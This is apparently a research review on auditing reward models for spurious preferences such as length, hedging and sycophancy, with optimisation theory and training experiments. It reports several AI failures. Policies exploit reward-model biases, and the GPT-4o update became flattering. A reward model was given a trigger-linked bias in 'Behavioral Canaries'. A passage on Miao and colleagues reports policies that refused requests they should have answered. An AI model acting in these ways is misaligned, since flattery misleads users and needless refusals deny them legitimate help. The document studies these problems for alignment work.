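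An auditor can guard against oversized doses by setting the dose to the natural gap between the contrasting texts, then comparing the effect of steering with the effect of the text edit. If steering at a middle layer has a much smaller effect than the edit, the model probably carries some of the feature elsewhere. If it has a much larger effect, the dose is probably changing something else.

### Steering the answer letter instead of the concept

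Steering can also act on the format of an answer. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then reassigned the letters and applied the same directions. A direction toward "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, but it might still favour C.

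With the original letters, steering shifted the models' log-probabilities toward the target by 4.63. Under the five other letter assignments, steering shifted them toward the original letter by 3.00 to 4.13 and toward the intended meaning by −0.97 to +2.18. Extracting the direction before the answer options appeared in the prompt removed 98% of the letter effect.

This problem does not occur in every test. On a different set of moral judgements, the effect of steering depended more on the answer's meaning than on its letter under all five reassignments. The same was true for Qwen in some tests. Sycophancy results conflicted across formats. Steering with a published sycophancy direction lowered the multiple-choice measure of sycophancy by 0.48 but raised sycophancy ratings of open-ended answers by 1.11, averaged over two Llama 2 models.

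This concern applies directly to judges that answer "A" or "B". Balancing the letters when extracting the direction, as Yang and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution, and so is retesting with the letters reassigned. A reward model doesn't output an answer letter, but its direction can still encode the surface form of the contrasting texts, such as a single opening phrase.

### Responses that move the wrong way

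Even when steering works on average, it often fails on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of the test answers away from the intended behaviour, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a similar range of 30 to 50% from earlier work.

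Steering was more reliable when the pairs used to extract the direction agreed with one another. The length of the average difference d measures this agreement:

‖d‖ = average of (length of each pair's difference × its cosine with d)

If the differences for all pairs point the same way, d is as long as a typical difference. For the most steerable behaviours, the typical difference was about twice as long as d, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5 if the differences have equal lengths. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, which corresponds to a cosine below 0.25. An auditor can calculate this ratio before doing any steering.

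Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced steering directions with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the directions performed similarly overall. Most of them succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, which suggests that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction.

A reward model is not necessarily failing when its reward for one response changes in the opposite direction from the average. Hedging, for example, may raise the reward for some responses and lower it for others only because some of the answers are right and some are wrong.

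### What text edits miss

Text edits avoid these problems because the reward model processes real text. Besides the rewriter's errors, their main weakness is that they cover only the wordings the auditor tries. In the credit study, a gender word and a set of first names gave effects with opposite signs for Fin-Llama3. An auditor who used only the gender word would have concluded that the model was biased against women. Several different edits of the same feature are therefore more informative than many examples of one edit.

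### Which method suits each feature

Text edits are the better starting point for length, formatting and sycophancy, because an auditor can change each one while controlling what else changes. Using both methods helps most with hedging.

| Feature | Main method | Why | What steering can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Remove redundant wording from long answers | The edit can keep every fact, while steering has no neutral length to start from | Removing a length direction shows whether one direction carries the preference, as it did in the DeBERTa model |
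| Formatting | Strip bold type and headings automatically | Every word stays the same and no rewriter is needed | Suppressing formatting features can test lists and tables, which are hard to convert to prose without other changes |
| Sycophancy | Add a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message | The response stays the same, and the auditor knows whether the user is right | Little so far, because removing one agreement direction reduced helpful agreement more than harmful agreement |
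| Hedging | Add several fixed phrases to right and wrong answers, then steer at a middle layer | Short phrases make clean edits but cover few ways of expressing doubt | Steering at the natural dose can test whether the preference extends beyond those phrases |

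## How a reward preference becomes a policy behaviour: the theory

Text edits and steering both estimate how much a reward model's score changes when one feature of a response changes. Training can change many features at once, because it makes whole responses more or less likely and each response combines many features. For example, if a policy's longer answers also tend to be more accurate, a reward for accuracy alone will make its answers longer. The theory of KL-penalised training shows how to calculate the size of such effects, at least in simple cases.

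### The policy that training aims for

Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. For each prompt, exactly one policy achieves the maximum:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, writes out the algebra. It amounts to rearranging the objective:

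average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π appears on the right only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory work from the 2000s, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

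A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's relative probability by exp(1/β). This factor is 1.22 when β = 5 and about 485 million when β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments. With a factor that large, a real training run is likely to stop well short of the optimum.

Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because Z(x) cancels it, but multiplying all the rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Fein and colleagues' hedging projection shrank the average gap in one Skywork model's scores. If it shrank all of that model's score differences by the same factor, training on the edited reward would be like training on the original with β almost four times as large.

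### How far a feature moves

Let f be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length, or a 1 or 0 for whether it hedges. To find the average of f under the optimal policy, weight the reference policy's responses by exp(r/β). Subtracting the original average gives an exact result, which Shapira and colleagues prove:

change in average f = Cov(f, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

Cov is the covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. Both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference policy's responses to one prompt.

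When the reward differences are small compared with β, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The 1 is a constant and has no covariance with anything, which leaves:

change in average f ≈ Cov(f, r) / β

Averaging this over prompts gives the expected change in the policy's behaviour. For a yes-or-no feature that appears in a share p of responses, it becomes:

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it) / β

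The difference in brackets is the naive estimate that Reber and colleagues warn against. It is a poor measure of a feature's causal effect on reward, but under weak optimisation the policy shifts in proportion to it, provided that the auditor calculates it by comparing the policy's own responses to the same prompt.

In the earlier example, the reward model gives 2 points for correctness and ignores length. Half the policy's answers are long, and these score 0.8 points higher on average because they are more often correct. With β = 5, the approximation predicts that the share of long answers will rise by 0.25 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.04, from 50% to 54%. The exact formula gives 53.8%.

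The factor p(1 − p) means that equally strong preferences can produce very different changes in behaviour. Suppose a reward model adds one point for hedging and one for lists, and neither feature is correlated with anything else. With β = 5, lists go from 50% of responses to about 55%. If the policy hedges in 2% of responses, hedging rises by 0.4 percentage points, about a thirteenth as much. An audit of the reward model would show the two preferences to be equally strong. Shapira and colleagues similarly argue that if a policy almost never endorses a user's false belief, training has very little agreement to amplify.

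Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, which is exact:

change in average f = N × Cov(f, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than this one. In the example, with ties broken at random, N = 2 gives a change of 0.10, which matches the rise from 50% to 60% long answers calculated earlier. Only the ranking of responses matters here, so rescaling the reward does not affect the result. In Shapira and colleagues' own best-of-N test, sycophancy moved in the direction predicted by the measured reward gap.

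### Several features at once

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_m f_m. The covariance of a feature with the reward is then a sum too:

change in average fⱼ ≈ [w₁ Cov(fⱼ, f₁) + w₂ Cov(fⱼ, f₂) + … + w_m Cov(fⱼ, f_m)] / β

Each feature moves because of its own weight and the weights on all features correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues show that this relationship is exact for any β if the features are normally distributed under the reference policy.

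Take a grader that gives length a weight of −0.2 and accurate detail a weight of 1. Both features have a variance of 1 in the policy's responses, their correlation is 0.5, and β is 5. Then:

change in length = (−0.2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 5 = +0.06

change in accurate detail = (1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 5 = +0.18

The policy's responses get longer by 0.06 standard deviations, although the grader penalises length whenever the content stays the same. The policy includes more detail because detail pays, and in this policy's writing detail takes space. A policy with a different style would respond differently to the same grader:

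| Correlation between length and accurate detail | Change in length (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | +0.12 |

A perfect text edit would show an effect of −0.2 in every row, and so would steering along a direction that contained only length, because both methods estimate the grader's weight on length. Forecasting the policy's behaviour also requires the covariances, which are properties of the policy and can't be found by examining the grader.

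The weights here are per standard deviation of the feature across the policy's responses, so the auditor would need to multiply a steering slope by how far the activation moves when the feature changes by one standard deviation.

For a single grader and a single policy, the auditor can measure the covariance between the feature and the reward directly, without steering or rewriting, by sampling several responses to each prompt from the reference policy and scoring them. The covariance includes the effects of every correlated feature, even ones the auditor hasn't thought of. This is the within-prompt comparison that Fein and colleagues made for length, applied to the policy that will be trained.

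The weights are still useful for deciding what to change. In the example, a developer who saw responses getting longer might assume that the grader rewards length and add a penalty. A text edit would show that the grader already penalises length. The developer could also use the weights to predict the effect of editing the grader. For example, removing the spurious penalty of −0.2 would raise the growth in length from 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations.

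### Four outcomes of correcting one bias

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when developers correct one bias in a reward model and then train on the result. They measure the bias by linear reliance, which is the vector of coefficients in the best linear prediction of the reward from a chosen list of features:

g = (average of ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of Φr)

Φ is the list of feature values for a response, and both averages are over the audit distribution. The standard correction subtracts the feature's estimated contribution:

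corrected reward = r − gᵢfᵢ

On the audit distribution, the correction reduces the reliance on feature i to zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so an audit of that feature is certain to pass. Lamparth and colleagues classify the correction's actual effect by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original.

| | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
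|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

They also count a case as substitution when quality stays the same but another spurious feature changes. If neither changes, the correction had no visible effect.

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature carried real information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the training with partial corrections to tell these causes apart. If some partial correction beats no correction, the full one was too strong. If none does, subtracting less won't help.

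A correction can also increase or decrease the overall size of the reward. In one example, removing a feature raises the mean squared reward from 1.25 to 2.0, because that feature had been partly cancelling two others. The corrected reward then has more weight relative to the same KL penalty.

### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

Their main theorem is that no score calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish these four outcomes. It applies to any score that depends on the original reward, the corrected reward, the features and the true quality of the audited responses. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and linear reliance. True quality is rarely available in real benchmarks, so the theorem holds even for auditors with more information than they would normally have.

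The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit set fixed, and changes only the reference policy. Call the three features length, confidence and accuracy. True quality is accuracy alone. The reward model adds all three with a weight of 1, and the correction removes length. By the formula for several features, removing a weight of 1 on length changes the outcome for any other feature by −Cov(feature, length)/β. The proof therefore needs only four reference policies in which length has different correlations with the other two features. With β = 5 and variances of 1, they could be:

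| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.10 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.10 | +0.10 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.10 | Overcorrection |

Each audit score is the same in all four rows because its inputs do not change. Linear reliance recovers the reward model's weights perfectly in this example, so measurement error is not the problem.

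"Substitution" is a slightly odd name for the third row, where confidence falls, but the definition counts a change in either direction. The proof also works with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, and confidence then rises by 0.10. That version is closer to what developers would worry about, and to Lamparth and colleagues' own training run, in which a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate.

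The theorem is about what audits can guarantee and doesn't show that they usually fail. An audit score may still predict the outcome well across the policies that developers actually use. The proof requires the audit set to differ from the reference policy's own responses, as public benchmarks normally do.

### Whether the theorem covers steering

As stated, the theorem does not cover steering in general, because it concerns scores and features on the audit distribution, while a steering slope at a middle layer also depends on the reward model's activations. The theorem comes closer to covering final-layer steering, because the slope there follows from the scores of the contrasting texts.

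The proof, however, extends easily to steering. The reward model is the same in all four cases, so its weights, activations and gradients on any fixed set of texts are the same too. The steering slope, the measured effect of a text edit and even a complete account of how the network computes its score would therefore be identical in all four. Examining the reward model's internals can't show how length and accuracy are correlated in another model's writing.

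Steering on the reference policy's own responses wouldn't be enough by itself, because the reward in the proof is linear and so the slope for each feature is 1 whatever text the auditor steers. The four policies differ in how the features vary together across their responses, which the auditor could measure without steering.

### Measuring on policy outputs

A companion theorem shows that an auditor can identify which of the four outcomes occurred from the outputs of the two trained policies, by measuring the change in true quality and in each of the other spurious features. The theorem nearly restates the definitions, since these changes define the outcomes, but it makes clear what developers should report. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported all of these changes. Twelve showed that quality improved in the trained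 policy but did not report changes across a stated list of other spurious features.

The second theorem assumes that the auditor can measure true quality and has listed the spurious features. In practice, a developer can rule out substitution only among the features it measured. The developer also needs an independent measure of quality, such as accuracy on questions with checkable answers, because a judge with the same preferences as the reward model would give high scores to the same mistakes.

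An auditor can estimate both optimal policies without training either, provided that the audit set consists of the reference policy's own responses and β is known. The auditor weights each response by exp(r/β), once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, and compares the weighted averages. This works poorly when the optimal policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, n weighted responses are about as informative as n × exp(−(s/β)²) unweighted ones. That is 37% of the sample when s equals β, but only about one response out of 10,000 when s is three times β.

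### Strong optimisation

The covariance rule describes how a feature first changes when optimisation begins. Shapira and colleagues prove that at every strength of optimisation, the next small change in a feature depends on its covariance with reward under the current policy. This covariance can change as the policy changes, so the direction in which the feature moves can change too.

Rare responses with very high rewards are one cause. Suppose half of a policy's responses to a mistaken user correct the mistake, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 95% of these score 0 while 5% score 4. Agreement earns 0.8 points less on average, so weak optimisation reduces it. Strong optimisation increases it:

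| β | Share of responses that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| No training | 50% |
| 5 | 46.5% |
| 1 | 57.5% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% |

An average treatment effect or an average slope would miss this, because both average the few responses that matter most together with all the others. The full distribution of rewards is more informative.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep agreement from rising. In this report's notation for β, the penalty is β log(m₁/m₀) when that value is positive, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses. In the example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.30 points, even though the reward model already scores corrections higher on average. With β = 5, no penalty is needed.

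### Nonlinear rewards

A nonlinear reward has no single weight for a feature, so the feature's average effect can depend on the responses used to measure it. In the earlier example, a hedge raises the reward by 1 point on wrong answers and lowers it by 1 point on right ones. These effects cancel on an audit set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but for a policy that answers 90% of questions correctly, adding a hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points on average. Measuring the effect on the policy's own responses reduces this mismatch.

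Nonlinearity also makes corrections depend on the audit set. In another of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, the reward includes both a feature and its square. When the audit set has the same average for that feature as the reference policy, the estimated reliance is +1.00, and removing this apparent bonus lowers true quality by 0.10. When the audit set's average is 1.5 standard deviations lower, the estimate is −1.40, and removing this apparent penalty raises true quality by 0.14. The reward model and reference policy are the same in both cases.

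### Imperfect training

The formula for the optimum assumes that the response probabilities for each prompt can change independently of those for other prompts. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a behaviour that increases reward on some prompts may spread to others where it doesn't. Training time and data are also limited. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that shared parameters and limited training could both alter the amplification they predict.

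The effective β may also differ from the nominal one. Many PPO implementations divide rewards by their standard deviation in each batch, which multiplies the effective β by that standard deviation. With a nominal β of 0.05 and a reward standard deviation of 6, the effective β is 0.3, and it shifts as the policy's responses change.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that without any penalty, when several responses are nearly tied for the highest reward, a tiny change in the reward can make the optimal policy jump from one to another. If two responses score 1.00 and 1.01, the optimal policy always gives the second, but lowering the second response's score by 0.02 makes the policy always give the first. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices (entropy regularisation) removes these jumps but somewhat reduces the reward the policy obtains. A KL penalty has a similar effect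 in this example. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that gives the two responses equal probability, the optimal policy gives the second response 55% of the time, and the same change in score lowers that to 45%.

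## Experiments that train or select policies

According to the theory, a policy's behaviour after training depends on both the reward model's preferences and how the policy already tends to write. Researchers can test this by training a policy on a reward model and measuring what it writes. Best-of-N sampling takes less compute, because it uses the reward model to select among the policy's responses without training the policy further. Most of the experiments concern length.

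### Training on length alone

The reward models that Singhal and colleagues built in 2023 gave much higher scores to longer answers. When the team trained policies on them with PPO, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Gains within a band can't come from longer responses. They made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure is partly an artefact, because those responses were already close to the length limit and couldn't get much longer.

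The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

A response at the target length scores 1, and one at half that length scores 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models simulating annotators then compared each policy's responses with those of the policy before PPO. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

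| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO on length, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length worked about as well as training on the reward model. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD the policy trained on length won more often than the longest of eight samples, even though its responses were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers. If so, rewarding length alone improved the content because this policy's longer answers also tended to be more descriptive.

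Newer reward models seem to increase response length much less. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a recent Skywork reward model, and the average response grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. However, they capped responses at 256 tokens during training and started from an instruction-tuned policy, so the reward model may be only part of the reason for the small increase.

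### Whether the correlation predicted the policy's length

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on reward models built from altered preference data. For each reward model, we can compare how strongly its scores correlate with length across responses to the same prompt with how long the resulting policy's responses are.

| Reward model's training data | WebGPT correlation | WebGPT tokens | Stack correlation | Stack tokens | RLCD correlation | RLCD tokens |
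|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 230 | 0.55 | 257 | 0.67 | 94 |
| Only pairs on which an earlier reward model was unsure | 0.67 | 141 | 0.31 | 244 | 0.57 | 97 |
| Extra pairs in which the loser answers a different question | 0.35 | 139 | 0.37 | 256 | 0.43 | 112 |
| Balanced for length | −0.13 | not reported | −0.09 | 148 | 0.62 | 82 |

On WebGPT and Stack, reward models with weaker correlations led to shorter responses. On RLCD the order nearly reversed, and the reward model with the weakest correlation led to the longest responses. Even where the order held, the size of the correlation predicted response length poorly. On WebGPT, correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 led to responses of almost the same length.

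A correlation doesn't measure how widely the rewards vary. Because the KL penalty is fixed in points of reward, two reward models with the same correlation can change a policy by different amounts. PPO also moves the policy away from the responses on which the correlation was measured. With only three or four reward models per dataset, chance could also explain some of the mismatches.

The balanced Stack data gave the most encouraging result. The policy's responses shrank from 203 to 148 tokens, and 57% of the time the simulated annotators preferred them to responses from the policy trained on the original reward model.

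### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a developer penalises length directly. They used GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty from the Skywork reward:

training reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four policies at each of three penalty strengths, for 600 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.02. They then tested the policies on questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For TriviaQA, they asked for an answer and a probability that it was right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

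| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
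| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The stronger penalty shortened responses by 17% compared with no penalty. It also made the policy less accurate on trivia and more confident. MMLU accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution, in which the pressure to exploit length moves to stated confidence. The side effects are real, but the evidence for that mechanism is weaker. Average confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap between them comes from the loss of accuracy. A preference for confident wording doesn't explain why more answers were wrong. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence caused the change, or whether the policy refused to answer more often. The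 size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the four runs at λ = 8 give accuracy a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52.

Confidence could have risen even if the reward model had no preference for it. If this policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, perhaps because they leave out hedges, penalising length will favour confidence too. Regressing reward on stated confidence among responses of similar length would help separate the two explanations.

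The runs without a penalty test more directly whether the policy picks up a preference from the reward model. Fein and colleagues found that this Skywork model strongly favours direct answers, and its accuracy falls by 27 points when the correct answer is hedged. Yet the policy's stated confidence was 0.81 before training on this model and 0.80 after. The policy also did not abandon a larger share of its right answers under pressure, although the reward model sometimes ranks a user's wrong answer first.

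Possible reasons are that stated confidence was already high, that the training prompts did not ask for a probability, and that 600 steps is a short run. Hedging in prose may also respond differently from a numerical confidence score. Lamparth and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Hosking and colleagues (2024) that RLHF makes writing more assertive, but the models in that comparison differed in base model and training data.

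According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three larger policies with the type of length penalty that Singhal's team had used. The policies' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was that they were too cautious and refused requests they should have answered. Miao and colleagues did not measure whether refusals were more common than without the penalty, so the result only suggests that the penalty had this side effect.

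### Two length corrections under best-of-64

Testing a correction with best-of-N sampling takes less compute than training a policy. Fein et al. and Lamparth et al. both report a test of two length corrections on five reward models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, with and without each correction.

The first correction was Fein and colleagues' projection, which removes a length direction from the final activation. For general instructions from AlpacaEval, they estimated the direction by comparing the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts. They then tested the correction on 512 other prompts.

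The second correction works on the scores alone. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it:

corrected reward = reward − estimated reward for a response of that length

It makes the estimate with a method called locally weighted regression. For each response, it fits a straight line to the rewards of responses with similar lengths and gives the closest lengths the most weight:

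weight = (1 − (distance / largest distance in the neighbourhood)³)³

A response halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood gets a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge gets zero. The method then refits the line several times, giving less weight to responses whose rewards are far from the line, so that a few unusual rewards don't distort the estimate. In the best-of-64 test, each neighbourhood contained a third of the responses.

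The calibration worked as intended on the pooled AlpacaEval prompts, where the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and the correlations within prompts did not improve for most of the reward models.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After projection | After calibration | Win rate, projection | Win rate, calibration |
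|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |

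The correlations are averages within prompts. The win rates compare the responses the corrected reward model chose with those the original chose, and are statistically adjusted for length. A win rate of 50% means no change in quality.

An example shows how the calibration can create a bias within prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while those to another have 300 and 400 words and both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four responses rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the pooled correlation but makes the longer response to each prompt score 0.8 points lower than the shorter one, so best-of-N would always choose the shorter response.

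On grade-school mathematics problems, the calibration had the opposite effect. It left all five reward models with a positive correlation within prompts, larger than before in the four newer ones. Perhaps harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, in which case the calibration would wrongly raise the scores of long solutions. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other four changed by at most 0.6 points.

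The projection brought the correlation closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval and left every correlation on the mathematics problems within 0.013 of zero. Average accuracy on those problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, entirely because the DeBERTa model's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the newer models' accuracies changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

The two papers judge these results differently. Fein and colleagues present the projection as successful for selecting responses too, because it improved the AlpacaEval win rate for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues emphasise the fifth, the AllenAI model, whose win rate fell to 46.2%. They list the projection as one of five published corrections, out of 30 reviewed, for which quality fell in at least one setting. They also decline to confirm the four improvements, because the test did not measure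 whether the selected responses became more sycophantic or overconfident.

Fein and Lamparth are authors of both papers, and the results are the same, so the disagreement is about standards. Of the two corrections, the projection looks better on this evidence, but it is not safe to apply to a new reward model without a test. Best-of-64 with a small policy also doesn't show what longer training would do.

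### How well a text edit predicted the selections

These results also allow a rough check on text edits. Fein and colleagues measured how much a reward model's accuracy changed when they padded the correct solution to a mathematics problem. The table compares those changes with the original within-prompt correlations from the best-of-64 test.

| Reward model | Effect of padding (points) | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Correlation, mathematics |
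|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | +34.2 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

The padding test ranked the five reward models in the same order as their AlpacaEval correlations, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But it got the direction wrong for all three Skywork models, which penalised padding yet gave somewhat higher scores to longer AlpacaEval responses. Both results can be right, because natural long answers usually contain more information and padding adds none.

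The order matched much less well on mathematics, the subject of the padding test. The AllenAI model had the strongest penalty for padding and a slightly positive correlation. But the four newer models' correlations were all close to zero, so small differences could easily change their order. A text edit may be useful for ranking reward models by how much they favour length, but this comparison doesn't support using it to predict whether a policy's responses will get longer.

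### Sycophancy in trained and deployed policies

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, corrected a reward model for sycophancy in a similar way. They trained a linear probe to recognise sycophantic responses from the reward model's activations, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Optimising for the corrected reward made several open language models less sycophantic.

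Their correction is a penalty that lowers the score as the probe's output rises, whereas projection only stops a direction from affecting the score. A penalty could therefore reduce sycophancy even when the original reward model is neutral towards it. It could also discourage a policy from agreeing with users who are right, which was the main drawback when Fein and colleagues removed an agreement direction. A test of the penalty should measure agreement with users who are right as well as with users who are wrong.

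Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training a policy to exploit a reward model's length bias also made it more sycophantic, and training it to exploit the sycophancy bias also made its responses longer. But in the responses to Reddit posts that Lamparth and colleagues analysed, those that endorsed the user were shorter, so the link between length and sycophancy seems to depend on the policy and the task. A developer therefore can't assume that a length penalty will always raise or always lower sycophancy.

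The best-known case in a deployed model is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later, after users noticed that the model had become flattering and too quick to agree. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

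OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The update also changed memory and training data, so the episode is not a controlled experiment, but it illustrates a limit of auditing one reward at a time. Adding a reward changes the relative weight of all the others, so a preference that one signal had held back can start to affect the policy.

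### How much of a bias reaches the policy

In *Behavioral Canaries*, the reward model gave extra reward for an unusual pattern, such as a string of emojis, when a document contained a trigger. The change in the pattern's log probability under the policies was 17 to 23% as large as this extra reward.

The percentage divides a change in log-probability by a number of reward points. Under the theory's optimal policy, a reward advantage of 0.48 points would raise a response's log-probability by about 0.48 when β = 1 and by 9.6 when β = 0.05. Doubling every reward would also change the ratio. The percentage therefore describes these training runs and isn't a general conversion rate from a reward model's bias to a policy's behaviour.

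The trigger made the pattern about 8% more likely than without it on the question-answering dataset, and about 13% more likely on the meeting-summary dataset. For a pattern that the policy almost never writes, either change would be too small to notice in ordinary use.

Signature-like strings in capital letters caused the largest shift, followed by emojis and then repeated punctuation. These differences could arise in the reward model or during the policy's training. The choice between PPO and GRPO made no statistically significant difference, and two small base models gave similar results.

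Training runs with the same design also differed from one another. For each dataset, the researchers trained 50 policies with the documents and 50 without them. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without the documents, the test detected 67% of those trained with them on one dataset and 60% on the other. Many of the rest were indistinguishable from policies trained without the documents. A forecast based on the reward model alone would miss this variation, and a single training run is weak evidence of whether a preference carries over to the policy.

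### When an unbiased reward model amplifies a bias

A policy can also pick up a bias that its reward model doesn't have. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a language model whose better answers also tended to contain an unwanted feature. Four outside reward models all preferred the version without the feature when the two responses had similar content. But when the same reward models selected among the language model's own responses, the feature became more common as the number of samples grew.

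The reward models were choosing the better answers, which also tended to have the feature. In a related test, Hahm and colleagues varied the strength of the link between quality and the feature. Selection amplified the feature even when the link was weak, but not when it was negligible. These experiments confirm the theory's prediction that a policy's own correlations can matter more than the reward model's preference. A text edit that held quality constant would have measured that preference correctly but led to a wrong forecast of how the policy would change.

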